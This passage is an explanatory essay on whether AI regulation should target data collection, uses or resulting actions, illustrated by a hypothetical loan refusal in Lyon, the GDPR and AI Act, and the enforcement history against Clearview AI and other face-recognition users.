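# Regulating AI by the data it takes in or by the actions it can trigger

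## Rules on data, rules on use and rules on action

Artificial intelligence is software that works out from the data it receives how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Legislators who regulate it have to choose what to restrict. They can limit the data that a company gathers and feeds to a system, or limit what the system is used for. Or they can leave both alone and intervene when a result affects someone, as when a bank turns down a loan, the police make an arrest or a program pays a bill.

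An input rule, such as a requirement to get consent, applies because of the data that someone collects, keeps or feeds to a system. A use rule applies because of what a system is for or what it produces. An action rule applies when a result changes something for a person or in the world. Hardly any statute contains only one kind of rule, and the European Union's two main laws in the field both combine them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, works mostly through input rules, while the AI Act, in force since August 2024, works mostly through use rules.

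### One loan application

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online to her bank for a loan of €8,000. At the collection stage, the form asks for her income, rent and employer, and for access to twelve months of transactions in an account she holds elsewhere. The bank scores applicants with a model it bought from a software company. The company trained the model on the records of several hundred thousand past borrowers, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", adjusting it until its predictions fitted those outcomes. The bank now feeds the woman's data into the model, which calculates an 11 percent chance that she will default. Engineers call this step inference. The bank refuses everyone above 8 percent, so it decides to refuse her. It then acts on that decision by sending the refusal, and she cannot buy the car she needs for work.

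Input rules apply at collection and at training. At collection, they cover whether the bank may read the applicant's transactions at all, and whether it needs twelve months of them or only three. The account will show payments to a pharmacy, perhaps to a church or a union, and none of those has much to do with whether the applicant can repay. Training raises a separate problem, because past borrowers gave their details to get a loan, not to help a software company build a product. Input rules also cover whether the company may have those records, and the answer is the same even if the model never leads to a refusal.

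A use rule would apply to the scoring. Legislators could forbid statistical scoring in consumer credit, allow it on conditions, or restrict what credit records are used for. The United States has long restricted the use of credit records through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* describes the act as confining credit data to certain decisions, such as those about creditworthiness, employment and housing. Under such a rule, the bank may use the score for the loan but may not sell it to a dating site.

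An action rule applies once the bank has refused her. It might require the bank to give reasons, to have a person review the case, or to correct a mistake in the record and score her again. The GDPR contains a rule of roughly this kind for automated decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement.

Inference, decision and action are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If a bank's software sends a loan refusal as soon as a score passes 8 percent, all three happen in less than a second, and the score in effect determines the outcome. If a loan officer looks at the score, hesitates and then refuses the loan, it is hard for anyone, perhaps including the officer, to tell how much of the decision was the officer's own.

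### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The woman's transactions and the 11 percent are both personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting, analyzing, sharing and deleting such data. An organization may do this only if it has one of six legal grounds: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows an organization to use personal data without consent when the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its reasons.

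Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and by a clear act, and can withdraw it later. The bank does not need consent for much of the loan application, since it has to look at the applicant's finances before it can offer the contract she has asked for. The software company had no contract with the past borrowers, so it would most likely rely on legitimate interest.

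A legal ground is not enough by itself. Data minimization allows the bank to take only the data that is relevant and necessary for its purpose, and twelve months of transactions could be more than that. Purpose limitation requires an organization to collect data for specified purposes and bars it from processing the data in ways incompatible with them. This second principle has features of both input rules and use rules, because it applies from the moment of collection but restricts what people do with the data afterwards.

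The GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of data, which organizations may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. National authorities enforce the GDPR. They can order an organization to stop processing data or to erase it, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

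### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act takes its method from product safety law. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. In Lyon, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Their duties depend mostly on the system's intended purpose, which the provider itself states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

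The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and some uses of biometrics. It allows high-risk systems, subject to added duties. Some of these systems are safety components in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Annex III lists judging the creditworthiness of individuals, so the software company must manage risks, check its training data, document the model, and build in logging and the means for human oversight before it sells the system. The bank must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system and keep the logs.

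If the company sold a similar model to predict which customers will open a newsletter, none of those duties for high-risk systems would apply. A bank that then used the newsletter model to assess loan applicants would take on the duties of a provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The legislators judged that keeping the original timetable would raise costs without good reason. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products.

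| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Two new bans, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
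| High-risk duties, Annex III (including credit scoring) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from Steptoe, stresses that duties already in force continued to apply. In December 2026, the GDPR therefore applies in full to the bank in Lyon, while the high-risk duties are still a year off. Those duties may take even longer to reach the bank's model. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

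The amendments also address a conflict between the two laws. Checking whether the model rejects one ethnic group more often than another requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of that information. Providers of high-risk systems already had narrow permission to process special-category data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, nobody passes the sensitive data on, and its holder deletes it after correcting the bias.

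### Collection or use

The debate over where privacy law should apply predates the AI Act. Privacy law used to rely on notice and consent, in which companies tell people what they collect and people agree or refuse. The debate grew out of the failure of this approach, which few dispute. Landau (2015) explains that notice makes little sense when data is collected in many small pieces, and that people face too many complicated choices for consent to be realistic. As a result, efforts to control how data is used were gaining attention at the time.

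The most influential argument for regulating how data is used appears in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST recommended that policy focus more on "actual uses" of data and less on collection and analysis. It defined actual uses as "specific events where something happens that can cause an adverse consequence" to a person or group.

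PCAST reasoned that when a company collects data, nobody can tell what it will later reveal, because a revealing fact may emerge only when the data is combined with another data set or analyzed with a new algorithm. Limits on collection will therefore miss much of what matters. They will also block useful work, since the medical and genetic records that could lead an insurer to deny someone coverage could also lead to better treatment. Deletion and anonymization don't solve the problem, because copies survive and people with enough other data can put the names back. Analysis does no harm until somebody uses its results, and PCAST concluded that regulation is most feasible at that point.

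In Lyon, PCAST would leave the transactions and the training largely alone and regulate the refusal, through standards of accuracy, a way for the woman to correct the record, and redress if the bank gets it wrong. That is an action rule, although PCAST's word was "uses", and the council also listed "a priori limitations on applications" among the policies it thought unlikely to work. The AI Act's sorting of systems by intended purpose is arguably such a limitation. PCAST did leave some room for collection rules in explicitly private settings, such as health measurement, where consent could mean something, though it added that the means for such consent did not yet exist.

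However, if nobody can foresee what a data set will reveal, the harms are also unforeseeable, and the people harmed will have had no say. PCAST could answer that a rule tied to harmful events needs no forecast, but someone must still notice the event and trace its cause. A refused applicant, for example, does not know which transaction led to the refusal. The council itself wanted records of where data came from, audits of access and continuous monitoring.

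Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that the special categories of data are arbitrary, too blurry to be useful, and easy to get around with proxies, which are permitted data that carry much of the same information as forbidden data. If the church payment is removed from the woman's file, her postcode, her surname and the shops she avoids on certain days may still point to her religion. Many privacy laws respond by protecting any data that supports a sensitive inference. But with machine learning most data supports some sensitive inference, so nearly all data becomes sensitive and most organizations are breaking the law. Solove concludes that legislators can learn nothing useful from the nature of the data, and that they should base the law on harm and risk.

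Solove's position differs slightly from PCAST's. He wants protection in proportion to the harm and risk in "data collection, use, and transfer", so the law could still reach a bank that collected dangerous records for no good reason. The best reply to him is that a well-funded company can dispute harm and risk for years, whereas a list of categories tells the person designing the loan form what to leave out. Solove shows that these lists have gaps, but they may still be useful.

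In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) argued that people have an interest in what companies collect even if the companies never misuse it. Writing from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, they named five threats that arise once the data exists. Outsiders can steal it, and employees can snoop, as a Google engineer did when spying on teenagers' accounts. The company can find new uses for it that customers would not want, and governments can demand it. People who feel watched may also speak and experiment less.

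Brookman and Hans argued that, of the five, a company's own controls can fully solve only the unwanted new uses, because those are the only ones the company controls entirely. Even that holds only until the company changes its mind, changes owners or goes bankrupt and sells its assets. Even an excellent policy on how the bank uses the woman's transactions does not stop a thief from copying them from its server. Brookman and Hans added that many of the companies US authorities had pursued were large ones with mature privacy programs. This is only limited evidence against such programs, because authorities tend to go after large companies and nobody knows how many violations the programs prevented.

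One can answer that the law can punish theft and snooping as acts, and that security rules lower the risk without depriving the bank of data it needs to lend. This answer is fair but incomplete. Brookman and Hans themselves denied that the interest in collection always outweighs commercial interests or always requires express consent, and they left open how much collection is too much.

Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, attacked the premise that data collection must be unregulated for data science to deliver its benefits, a view she called "big data exceptionalism". She argued that this view rests on ambiguous terms, flawed arguments and exaggerated claims about the public interest, and that it fits the dominant companies' business model suspiciously well. PCAST's working group included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft.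 Their presence does not refute the council's arguments, but it is a reason to check the claim that limits on collection would do severe economic damage.

Her deeper objection concerns power. "Simply having the data gives actors the power, even if they don't exercise it," she said in a lecture reported in the Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016). Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, connects this with the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's affairs. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still not free. If that is right, the bank that holds a year of data about the woman's life already has power over her, whether or not it ever turns her down, and a rule that applies only to uses or actions cannot correct that. Nissenbaum's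 example was Google's Street View vehicles, which photographed houses and also picked up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals. On the use-only view, Google had done nothing wrong until it used the signals.

Nissenbaum answered the complaint that nobody can stop collection by saying that "difficult does not mean impossible", and that governments still fight financial fraud even though it is hard to end. A better objection to her view is that domination depends on more than possession of data. In *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, Sorell examines the mass gathering of telephone and internet records by intelligence agencies. He finds domination only on a modest scale, where oversight of the agencies fails, and his main complaint is about excessive secrecy. Sorell writes about the state, but his point also applies to banks. If strong oversight removes the arbitrary part of a data holder's power,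 the law can regulate the holder and need not always forbid it to hold the data. How reassuring this is depends on how good the oversight is. O'Reilly reports that Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar, expects companies to collect everything if they are free to collect and to decide which uses are harmful.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and denies that collection in itself violates it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it passes. For example, an applicant can appropriately give her bank her salary details, but it would be inappropriate for her pharmacy to send the bank her prescriptions. An input rule based on this definition can specify which flows to allow, rather than only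 requiring less collection. But Nissenbaum concedes that privacy norms miss raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, because these seem to have no meaning of their own, and companies build their inferences from such signals.

For the woman in Lyon, these arguments mostly address different dangers. If the bank infers an illness from her grocery bills, a limit on collecting health data will not help her, and PCAST and Solove have the stronger argument. If someone steals the file, or the bank's new owner sells it, she would have been better off if the bank had never had it.

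### The same argument about AI

With AI, the dispute has moved from privacy to harmful outputs in general. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) want regulation to target inputs, above all the data a system uses in operation. They object that the AI Act, in its 2023 draft, works backward from possible harms to ways of preventing them. That approach may work for a product like a toaster, but they think a technology with so many applications has too many possible harms, so legislators end up with rules that are very complex and poorly targeted.

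They also criticize the Act's own input rules. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but they point out that nobody can check for errors without already knowing the truth the data should capture. They distinguish errors that only add noise from errors that correlate with the outcome, which bias credit scores. Data can also become outdated: repayment records from years of low interest rates may be a poor guide to borrowers when rates are high. The adopted Act meets part of this criticism, since it requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the intended purpose.

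They propose liability instead of advance requirements, and assign it according to where the problem with the data came from and whether the system keeps changing. Suppose the software company trains the credit model once and sells it. If the economy shifts and the old patterns no longer hold, the company would be liable, because the change came from outside and only the company can retrain the model. If applicants learn to game the score by moving money between accounts, the bank would be liable. If the model keeps learning from new applications, the company and the bank would be jointly liable for the gaming. A developer could avoid liability only by sufficiently disclosing its inputs.

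So an argument for regulating inputs ends in a rule that applies after a harmful outcome. In the terms used above, it is an action rule meant to make companies keep track of their data. This seems more a strength of the proposal than a confusion, but the woman has to suffer the wrongful refusal, and find out about it, before the rule applies.

The case for regulating uses starts from the same versatility. Lawful, accurate and representative data can still produce a model that a lender uses to find people desperate enough to accept ruinous interest, and inspecting the data would not reveal the problem. The AI Act's new ban on intimate images takes this approach. EU legislators wrote that it should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for making such pictures of people who have not consented, or one that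 foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it by using a system for that purpose. The legislators mention cleaning the training data only as one of many possible safeguards.

Use rules are weak where they rely on a system's intended purpose, because the provider defines that purpose. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't list credit scoring as a purpose, yet a loan officer can paste an application into the chatbot and ask whether to lend. The Act can then treat the bank as a provider, but only if someone finds out what the officer typed.

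Action rules often depend on a person to check the machine, and Kretschmer and colleagues raise a serious objection to this. A bank that scores thousands of applicants can review only a sample, which will seldom include rare errors. People also react slowly, and there is evidence that they are poor judges of whether an algorithm is working as it should. Experts who could judge better have more valuable work to do.

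### Four questions

One can compare laws of these kinds by asking when each rule applies, what a regulator must see to find a breach, what the rule does not cover, and what remedy follows a breach.

In the loan example, the rules differ most clearly in when they apply. An input rule applies when the bank opens the woman's transaction history, and it applied to the past borrowers' data years before she filled in the form. The AI Act's duties start to apply to the software company before the first sale. A rule about refusals applies only if the bank turns her down, starting on the day she gets the letter.

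The evidence a regulator needs also differs among the three kinds of rule. To find that the bank collected too much data, an inspector needs the form, the files and the bank's stated purpose, but not the model. To find misuse, the inspector must know how the bank uses the score, which may differ from the use described in its contract with the software company. An investigation of a wrongful refusal starts with the refusal itself, which the applicant can supply, but showing why it happened requires logs that only the bank or the software company holds.

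Each kind of rule has gaps. Limits on collection do not cover inferences drawn from permitted data. The AI Act's rules on use do not cover purposes that nobody declared or that are missing from its list. Rules on action do not cover a stolen file, or a person who never applied to a bank because she guessed it would refuse her.

An authority that finds unlawful collection can order the bank or the company to erase the records, but erasing a past borrower's record does not by itself remove what the model learned from it. Taking the model off the market protects later applicants but does not reverse the refusal the woman has already received. Reopening her case may get her the loan, but others refused because of the same fault stay refused unless they complain too.

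## Clearview AI: a face database built without consent

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells face searches to police and security agencies. It copies photographs from public websites without asking for consent and converts the faces in them into numbers, so that a customer with a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of the same person. Most people in its database have never dealt with the company. European authorities have been ruling against Clearview since 2021, and in that time the database has grown from a few billion images to more than 60 billion. That makes Clearview the obvious example for anyone who thinks that rules on collecting data do not work.

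### From photograph to search result

The most detailed public account of the system comes from litigation in Britain, where Clearview's general counsel gave evidence. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces the findings of fact. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and copy every image they find, along with the page's address, any caption, the name and description on the social media profile, and any data the camera saved with the photo. Software then discards the images without faces. In 2022 the database was growing by an estimated 75 million images a day. Many websites have a file, robots.txt, that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Clearview's own crawlers are programmed to follow these files, but the company also buys images from contractors whose crawlers do not. None of the crawlers accesses password-protected pages.

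An algorithm then turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates. Two photographs of the same person should produce vectors that are closer together than those of different people. When a customer uploads a picture, the system computes its vector, finds stored vectors that are close enough, and returns up to 120 images ranked by similarity, each with a link to its source. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The customer must judge whether two pictures show the same person, and separate rules govern what police may do with a match. The algorithm scored above 99 percent in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though on far smaller collections of faces than Clearview's.

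### Where the GDPR's input rules apply

Copying a photograph of an identifiable person counts as processing personal data, so Clearview needed a legal ground before its crawlers saved the first photo. It had neither consent nor a contract, so in practice the only ground left was legitimate interest. The French authority rejected that ground in 2022, reasoning that people who put a photo on a public page do not expect a company to use it to build a face search engine. Regulators also found that Clearview had failed in its duty to tell people that it had obtained their data from other sources.

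Under the GDPR, an ordinary photograph is not biometric data, even though friends can recognize the person in it. The strictest rule applies once software processes the face in a way that allows unique identification, so Clearview breaks it when its algorithm computes a vector from the face. The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but it fits badly here because someone who posts a wedding picture has not published the vectors computed from it, and the other guests did not post the picture themselves.

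The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found further breaches at the storage stage. Clearview had no process to stop it from keeping data indefinitely, and it had infringed people's rights to see their data, have it erased and object to its use. People can do little with those rights if they don't know they are in the database.

All these breaches are complete before a customer runs a search, so a regulator need not show that a match led to a wrongful arrest or any other outcome. The regulator must still discover the crawling, which the people in the photographs cannot notice. Clearview became widely known only when The New York Times reported on it in January 2020.

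### Fines without payment

Five authorities have fined the company under the GDPR or its UK version.

| Country | Decision | Fine | Orders and further penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop and delete; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete; €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the order |
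| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with up to €5.1 million in penalties for non-compliance |

The Dutch authority announced its fine on 3 September 2024. Clearview did not file an objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable and said that the GDPR did not apply to the company, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

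Clearview has been right so far, at least about enforcement. Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines* cites the Austrian privacy group noyb, which said in October 2025 that Clearview had yet to pay the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines. There is no public sign that it has deleted Europeans' pictures either. The company has no European office to search or bank account to freeze, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

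Noyb therefore turned to criminal law, filing a complaint in Austria on 28 October 2025 against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A conviction would at least affect managers who want to travel to Europe.

### Whether matching faces is monitoring

Clearview has challenged the British fine in court, mainly by arguing that UK law does not cover the company. The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe only if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its processing is "related to" monitoring their behavior there. The UK kept this test when it left the EU. Clearview has no UK office, and British customers ran 721 searches during a trial of its service that ended in March 2020. So the ICO had to show that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring people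 in the UK for its findings about legal grounds or storage to apply.

Clearview argues that monitoring means watching somebody, or at least analyzing what they do. It says that none of its employees can see the data, that the vectors record the shape of a face, that the database does not sort people by behavior, and that the company cannot know what a police force does with its results. If the law targets monitoring, Clearview says, regulators should act against whoever does the monitoring.

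The ICO answered with the example of a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. It argued that the hotel monitors its guests even if nobody plays the recording, because the hotel made it in case somebody needs it. The Upper Tribunal agreed in October 2025. It described a file in evidence that showed one man with the same child over time, smoking, performing a particular song, holding a large number of dollar bills, and in more than one police mugshot. Clearview had gathered and sorted all this before any customer asked about him. The company did not sort the material by behavior, but the judges pointed out that anyone who wants to monitor people would file it by person.

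This reasoning is persuasive about Clearview, but the principle is broad, since an ordinary search engine also collects names and pictures automatically and keeps them for later searches. Purpose limits the ruling. The tribunal counted collection "with a view to" later profiling, and Clearview had marketed its service as a way to learn about individuals. So a court must consider how a foreign company like Clearview intends its data to be used before applying the GDPR's input rules.

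Clearview's plans may weaken its argument. In *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina reported in September 2026 that the company was testing a tool that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates.

### Whether serving foreign police is a defense

Clearview's customers are foreign governments and their contractors. Clearview and the UK regulator, the ICO, both accept that British data protection law does not bind a foreign police force. Clearview argued that an officer's upload and its own search are "two sides of the same coin", so regulating the search would indirectly regulate the foreign state. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, the lower court in the case, held that Clearview's work for these customers fell outside the scope of the law and that the ICO had no power to fine it.

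The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision. It read the GDPR's exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law" as covering only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves. It found no authority for extending a state's immunity to an independent private supplier, and Clearview had denied being any government's agent. The crawling also takes place before an officer uploads anything. Clearview's worry has some substance, since a British regulator's deletion order could change what a sheriff in Texas can search. But any rule on a police supplier's products has some such effect, and governments don't usually exempt their suppliers from the law for that reason.

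The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three grounds, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview must first persuade the court that it does not itself monitor behavior. It must then show either that its processing is unrelated to its customers' monitoring or that work for foreign states is exempt. Clearview also argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

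No judgment had appeared by 5 December 2026. Even a defeat for Clearview would not settle the fine. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal. More than four years after the ICO's decision, no British court has ruled on whether the scraping itself was lawful.

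### Illinois and the right to sue

An American state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, has had more effect on the company. It forbids private companies to collect a scan of someone's face geometry unless they first explain in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It also forbids them to sell such data. Individuals can sue over a violation, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't need to show any further harm.

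The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that a plaintiff can recover once per person, not once per scan, even in older cases, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports. If Clearview holds the faces of half of Illinois's more than 12 million residents, damages at the lower rate would still exceed $6 billion. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024.

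The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with BIPA. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and not to serve Illinois police for five years. The main result of this lawsuit about consent was therefore a limit on who may buy searches.

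Clearview also tried to keep Illinois out of its database. It blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them in the state, and it stopped computing vectors for images from Illinois servers or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". But by its own estimate, only 2 percent of its images carry location data. A photo of a Chicago resident that a cousin posts from a beach in Florida will probably get through all these filters.

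A separate class action sought money. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, writes that the first negotiations collapsed because Clearview could not pay a large sum. The parties then agreed on an unusual payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company, worth around $52 million at the 2024 valuation. The class would collect if Clearview went public, merged or was bought. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the revenue earned since the settlement's final approval. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else in the country would get one.

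All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. A district judge approved it in March 2025. Two class members objected that the deal tied their compensation to the growth of the business they were complaining about and that it did nothing to stop the scraping.

On 13 July 2026 the appeals court vacated the approval because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get a single share. The court saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or letting the scraping continue. Hamilton noted that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that it might have used up its assets in a trial before paying anyone. The case has gone back to the district court without an approved settlement. The objectors had still identified a real difficulty, which is that once damages far exceed what a company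 owns, the people it wronged can get paid only if it stays in business.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act, which could almost describe Clearview, bans marketing or using AI systems that build or enlarge a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of people's pictures from websites or security camera footage. As one of the Act's eight original bans, it already applies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike most of the Act, this ban depends on how someone gathered the images. It has no exception for police or serious crimes.

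That strictness can prevent useful searches. Clearview AI announced on 2 October 2026 that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force had located 34 missing children and teenagers (*Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location*, 2026). The figure comes from the company and does not show how many of them the police would have found by other means, but there is no reason to think the technology is useless. PCAST's approach would keep the database and restrict the searches, perhaps to missing children and violent crime. EU legislators decided that the database should not exist, even if some searches might do good.

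The ban still depends partly on purpose, because it covers only databases for facial recognition. It does not apply to a company that scrapes the same faces to train an image generator. The ban also covers only "untargeted" scraping, which, under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, does not include looking online for pictures of one particular suspect.

The ban probably has little effect on Clearview's present business. The AI Act covers companies that put a system on the EU market, deployers in the EU, and cases where someone uses a system's output there. Unlike the GDPR, it does not cover a company just because it monitors people in the EU. A company that operates from the United States, copying the faces of people in France and selling searches only to American police, therefore seems to be outside the Act but not the GDPR. The ban is more useful against a European imitator,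 because the authority would not have to weigh anyone's legitimate interest before acting.

### Deleting a model or banning its use

American regulators have tried two other remedies for misused face data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The company had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology for business customers, and kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts.

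The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures, the face vectors it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It included no fine. Deleting the models also removed what they had learned from the photos, which erasing the past borrowers' records in Lyon would not do. But the order may have had little effect on Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision and said that its latest model used no data from Ever's users. A regulator also needs good records of which data went into which model to tell what a company must destroy.

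The FTC's 2023 case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid concerned how it used face recognition in its stores. Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of stores used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, often from grainy pictures. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years.

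Both companies had to delete data and models, but Everalbum could build a new face recognition system the next day if it got consent, while Rite Aid could not use even an accurate one. A ban on use is easier to check, because an inspector can visit a store and ask what the cameras are connected to, while verifying deletion requires access to a company's servers and backups. But the ban applied only to Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025, and other retailers could keep buying similar systems.

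An order like the one against Everalbum would probably put Clearview out of business, since the database is its product. The FTC has not issued one, and it would need a different legal theory from the one it used against Everalbum, which broke a promise to its users. Clearview made no promises to the people whose photos it scraped. The ACLU settlement is more like the Rite Aid ban, although Clearview can still serve government customers.

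### Failed rules or short reach

Clearview broke nearly all the input rules, paid almost nothing in Europe and kept growing, which is the case against such rules. The usual reply, which has good evidence behind it, is that this shows only how hard it is to enforce any law against a company on another continent. Everalbum, which was in California, accepted an order to delete its models. Sweden's data protection authority could not easily reach Clearview, but in 2021 it fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service. In Illinois, where courts could enforce a judgment, Clearview gave up its private customers across the country. A Dutch use rule forbidding Clearview to sell searches to private detectives would have been just as hard to enforce from The Hague as the Dutch order to stop scraping.

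However, distance weakens rules on data collection more than rules on actions. Someone using a server in Virginia can copy the faces of everyone in Lyon, but an arrest in Lyon takes a French police officer, and French courts have jurisdiction over that officer. A country that relies on action rules can therefore protect people from much of what happens on its own territory, wherever the database is. It can do little for a Lyon resident whom police misidentify in New York.

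Giving up on input rules would also leave much to Clearview's discretion. Its early customers included private businesses, such as the department store chain Macy's, and the class action plaintiffs alleged that it had given access to political allies, including members of Congress. Brookman and Hans had warned of such uses. The British tribunals found that only Clearview's own choice prevented it from returning to commercial customers outside the UK and EU, although the ACLU settlement restricts this in the United States.

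Illinois courts had full power over Clearview, so weak legal reach does not fully explain what happened there. The ACLU settlement left the database in place, and the filters that followed probably miss most pictures of Illinois residents. Hamilton records that when new state biometric privacy laws required it, Clearview has since extended its opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in a state. This suggests that the company adjusts to laws that can hurt it. But an opt-out helps only people who have heard of Clearview, and BIPA was supposed to make the company ask people for consent first.

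## Police face recognition in public places

Police use face recognition in public places in two main ways. For live recognition, they mount cameras on a van or lamppost, film everyone who walks past, and use software to compare each face with a watchlist of people they are looking for. For retrospective recognition, they take a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's security video, and search a database of known faces. In both cases the software works much like Clearview's, but British forces mainly search their own custody photographs rather than pictures scraped from the web.

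### One camera under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the same camera and software can be illegal, high-risk or nearly free of duties, depending on who uses them, for what purpose, and how soon after filming.

| Who uses it, and for what | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan a shopping street live for people wanted for shoplifting | Banned |
| Police scan a station live for a kidnapped child | Allowed if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves |
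| Police search a mugshot database for a face from a robbery video | High-risk, but needs no approval when the aim is to find a first suspect |
| A supermarket scans shoppers live for people it has barred | High-risk |
| An office door compares an employee's face with the photo on her own pass | Not high-risk |
| An intelligence agency scans a square for national security | Outside the Act |

Other laws can forbid what the AI Act allows. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million under the GDPR for scanning shoppers to find people courts had barred from its stores. Police work on crime falls under a parallel EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, instead of the GDPR. The directive lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary and where the law provides for it.

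### The ban on live searches

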